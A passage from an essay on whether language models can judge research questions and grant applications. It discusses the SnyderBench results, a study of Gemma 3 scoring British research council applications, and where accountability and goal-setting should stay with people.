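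Hall and Myers also found that the human graders didn't consistently agree on the value of the questions. They suggest that the models may have lost because they lack a sense of what makes a political question important, or because there is no stable standard of importance for them to learn.

The models' losses are some evidence for a standard. If graders' choices had nothing to do with the proposals, every model would win about half the time, so consistent losses suggest that graders saw something better in Snyder's questions. Disagreements between individual graders can average out, as they did in *Ideation Arena*. But some of the graders were language models, and if most of the losses came from their verdicts, the losses might only reflect a preference that the models share.

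Even if there is a standard, the comparison may exaggerate the models' weakness. Snyder's entries were highly cited papers chosen from a long career, while the models' entries were all their usable attempts. Most political scientists' proposals might also lose to Snyder's best-known questions. Having some political scientists write proposals under the same conditions as the models would show whether the models are worse than ordinary experts or only worse than an exceptional expert's best work.

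The graders' disagreement is the evidence for the second explanation. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question might be a "relational good", meaning something people value because a person made it, an idea they connect with the economist Alex Imas. But the graders didn't know who had written each proposal, so this could explain the results only if they could often guess.

Disagreement among a small group of PhD candidates also doesn't prove that no standard exists. Agreement can depend on the procedure, as it did in the TASTE study, and perhaps on the field. Bao and colleagues suggest that social science may have more competing views than other fields.

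A better test would give the same pairs to two separate panels and let each discuss them before voting. If the panels agreed and the models still did worse, the models would probably lack judgement. If the panels disagreed even after discussion, there would be little for a model to learn. The experts might also disagree in predictable ways, with historians preferring one set of questions and economists another. A model could then learn both sets of preferences, but somebody would still have to choose between them.

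A poorly chosen research question can waste years of competent work, and unlike a faulty experiment, it may never produce a result that reveals the mistake. For now, it makes sense for researchers to choose the questions, using models to generate candidates and arguments for them.

### Deciding what to fund

Funders are under pressure to automate more of this work. UKRI has changed its assessment process to speed up decisions and respond to generative AI. In *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, Salmon (2026) attributes very high application volumes and low success rates to tighter budgets as well as AI-assisted applications.

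The evidence for letting models make the final decision is weak. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six open-weight models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. Scores from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, correlated at 0.19 on average with individual reviewers' scores, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. They correlated at only 0.14 with the scores of individual funding panel members, compared with 0.38 between two members.

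Gemma 3 predicted a reviewer's score almost as well as a second reviewer did, but it was much worse than a second panellist at predicting a panellist's score. Averaging its score over ten runs helped it in both comparisons. Panellists may agree with each other partly because they work from the same reviews. Gemma 3 is also small and dated, and a stronger model might do better.

Yusuf suggests that such scores could replace one reviewer or identify the weakest applications for early rejection. Replacing one reviewer is safer, because the other reviewers can outvote a bad score, while early rejection leaves nobody to correct it. Applicants could also learn to write for the automated judge. Ananya (2026) reports that existing tools for vetting science are easy to fool.

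A funding decision can go wrong even when every score is accurate. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two imaginary projects on AI-driven news. One concerns a language with few speakers and has no dataset or agreed measure of success. The other concerns a widely used English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel could fairly call the second project more feasible, but if feasibility keeps deciding the competition, researchers will keep neglecting the less widely spoken language because they neglected it before. An automated judge trained on past awards would probably learn to make the same choice.

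### When a better judge would be enough

Some of this work needs experts only because today's automated judges are weak. If a judge passed 95% of the good ideas in the shortlisting example and 10% of the others, experts would read about 143 ideas and lose only two or three good ones. Few funders would then need experts for the first reading. Funders could audit the judge to check that it was still this accurate, and return the work to experts if it wasn't. The same applies to checking soundness and improving designs. This change could come quickly, given how fast models have improved at study design.

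Accountability would still matter even if the automated judge were that good. Someone whose application fails may want reasons and a chance to appeal, and a person with the authority to reverse the decision has to respond. Turner argues that an accountable person should also decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal to publish.

An official can take real responsibility for the shortlist without reading everything if they set the automated judge's pass mark, publish its error rate, order audits and hear appeals. Signing 685 rejections unread doesn't amount to taking responsibility, even though a person has technically approved each one.

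The right to set goals is separate from accuracy and accountability. Even if a judge could predict exactly what each of Trattner and LaRosa's two projects would discover, the funder would still have to decide how much it matters to serve speakers of a small language. Experts' knowledge doesn't settle that either. If the money is public, the panel's authority to choose comes from the public body that appointed it, and that body could instead give some of the choice to the people who speak the language.

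The two explanations of SnyderBench therefore have different consequences. If some questions are more valuable by a standard that careful people share, a better model could learn to recognise them and give good advice. If value depends on what people want from research, a model can only predict or adopt somebody's preferences, and people have to decide whose. A group leader can let a model choose a project for the leader's own time, but a public funder that does the same is handing the model a choice it makes on other people's behalf.
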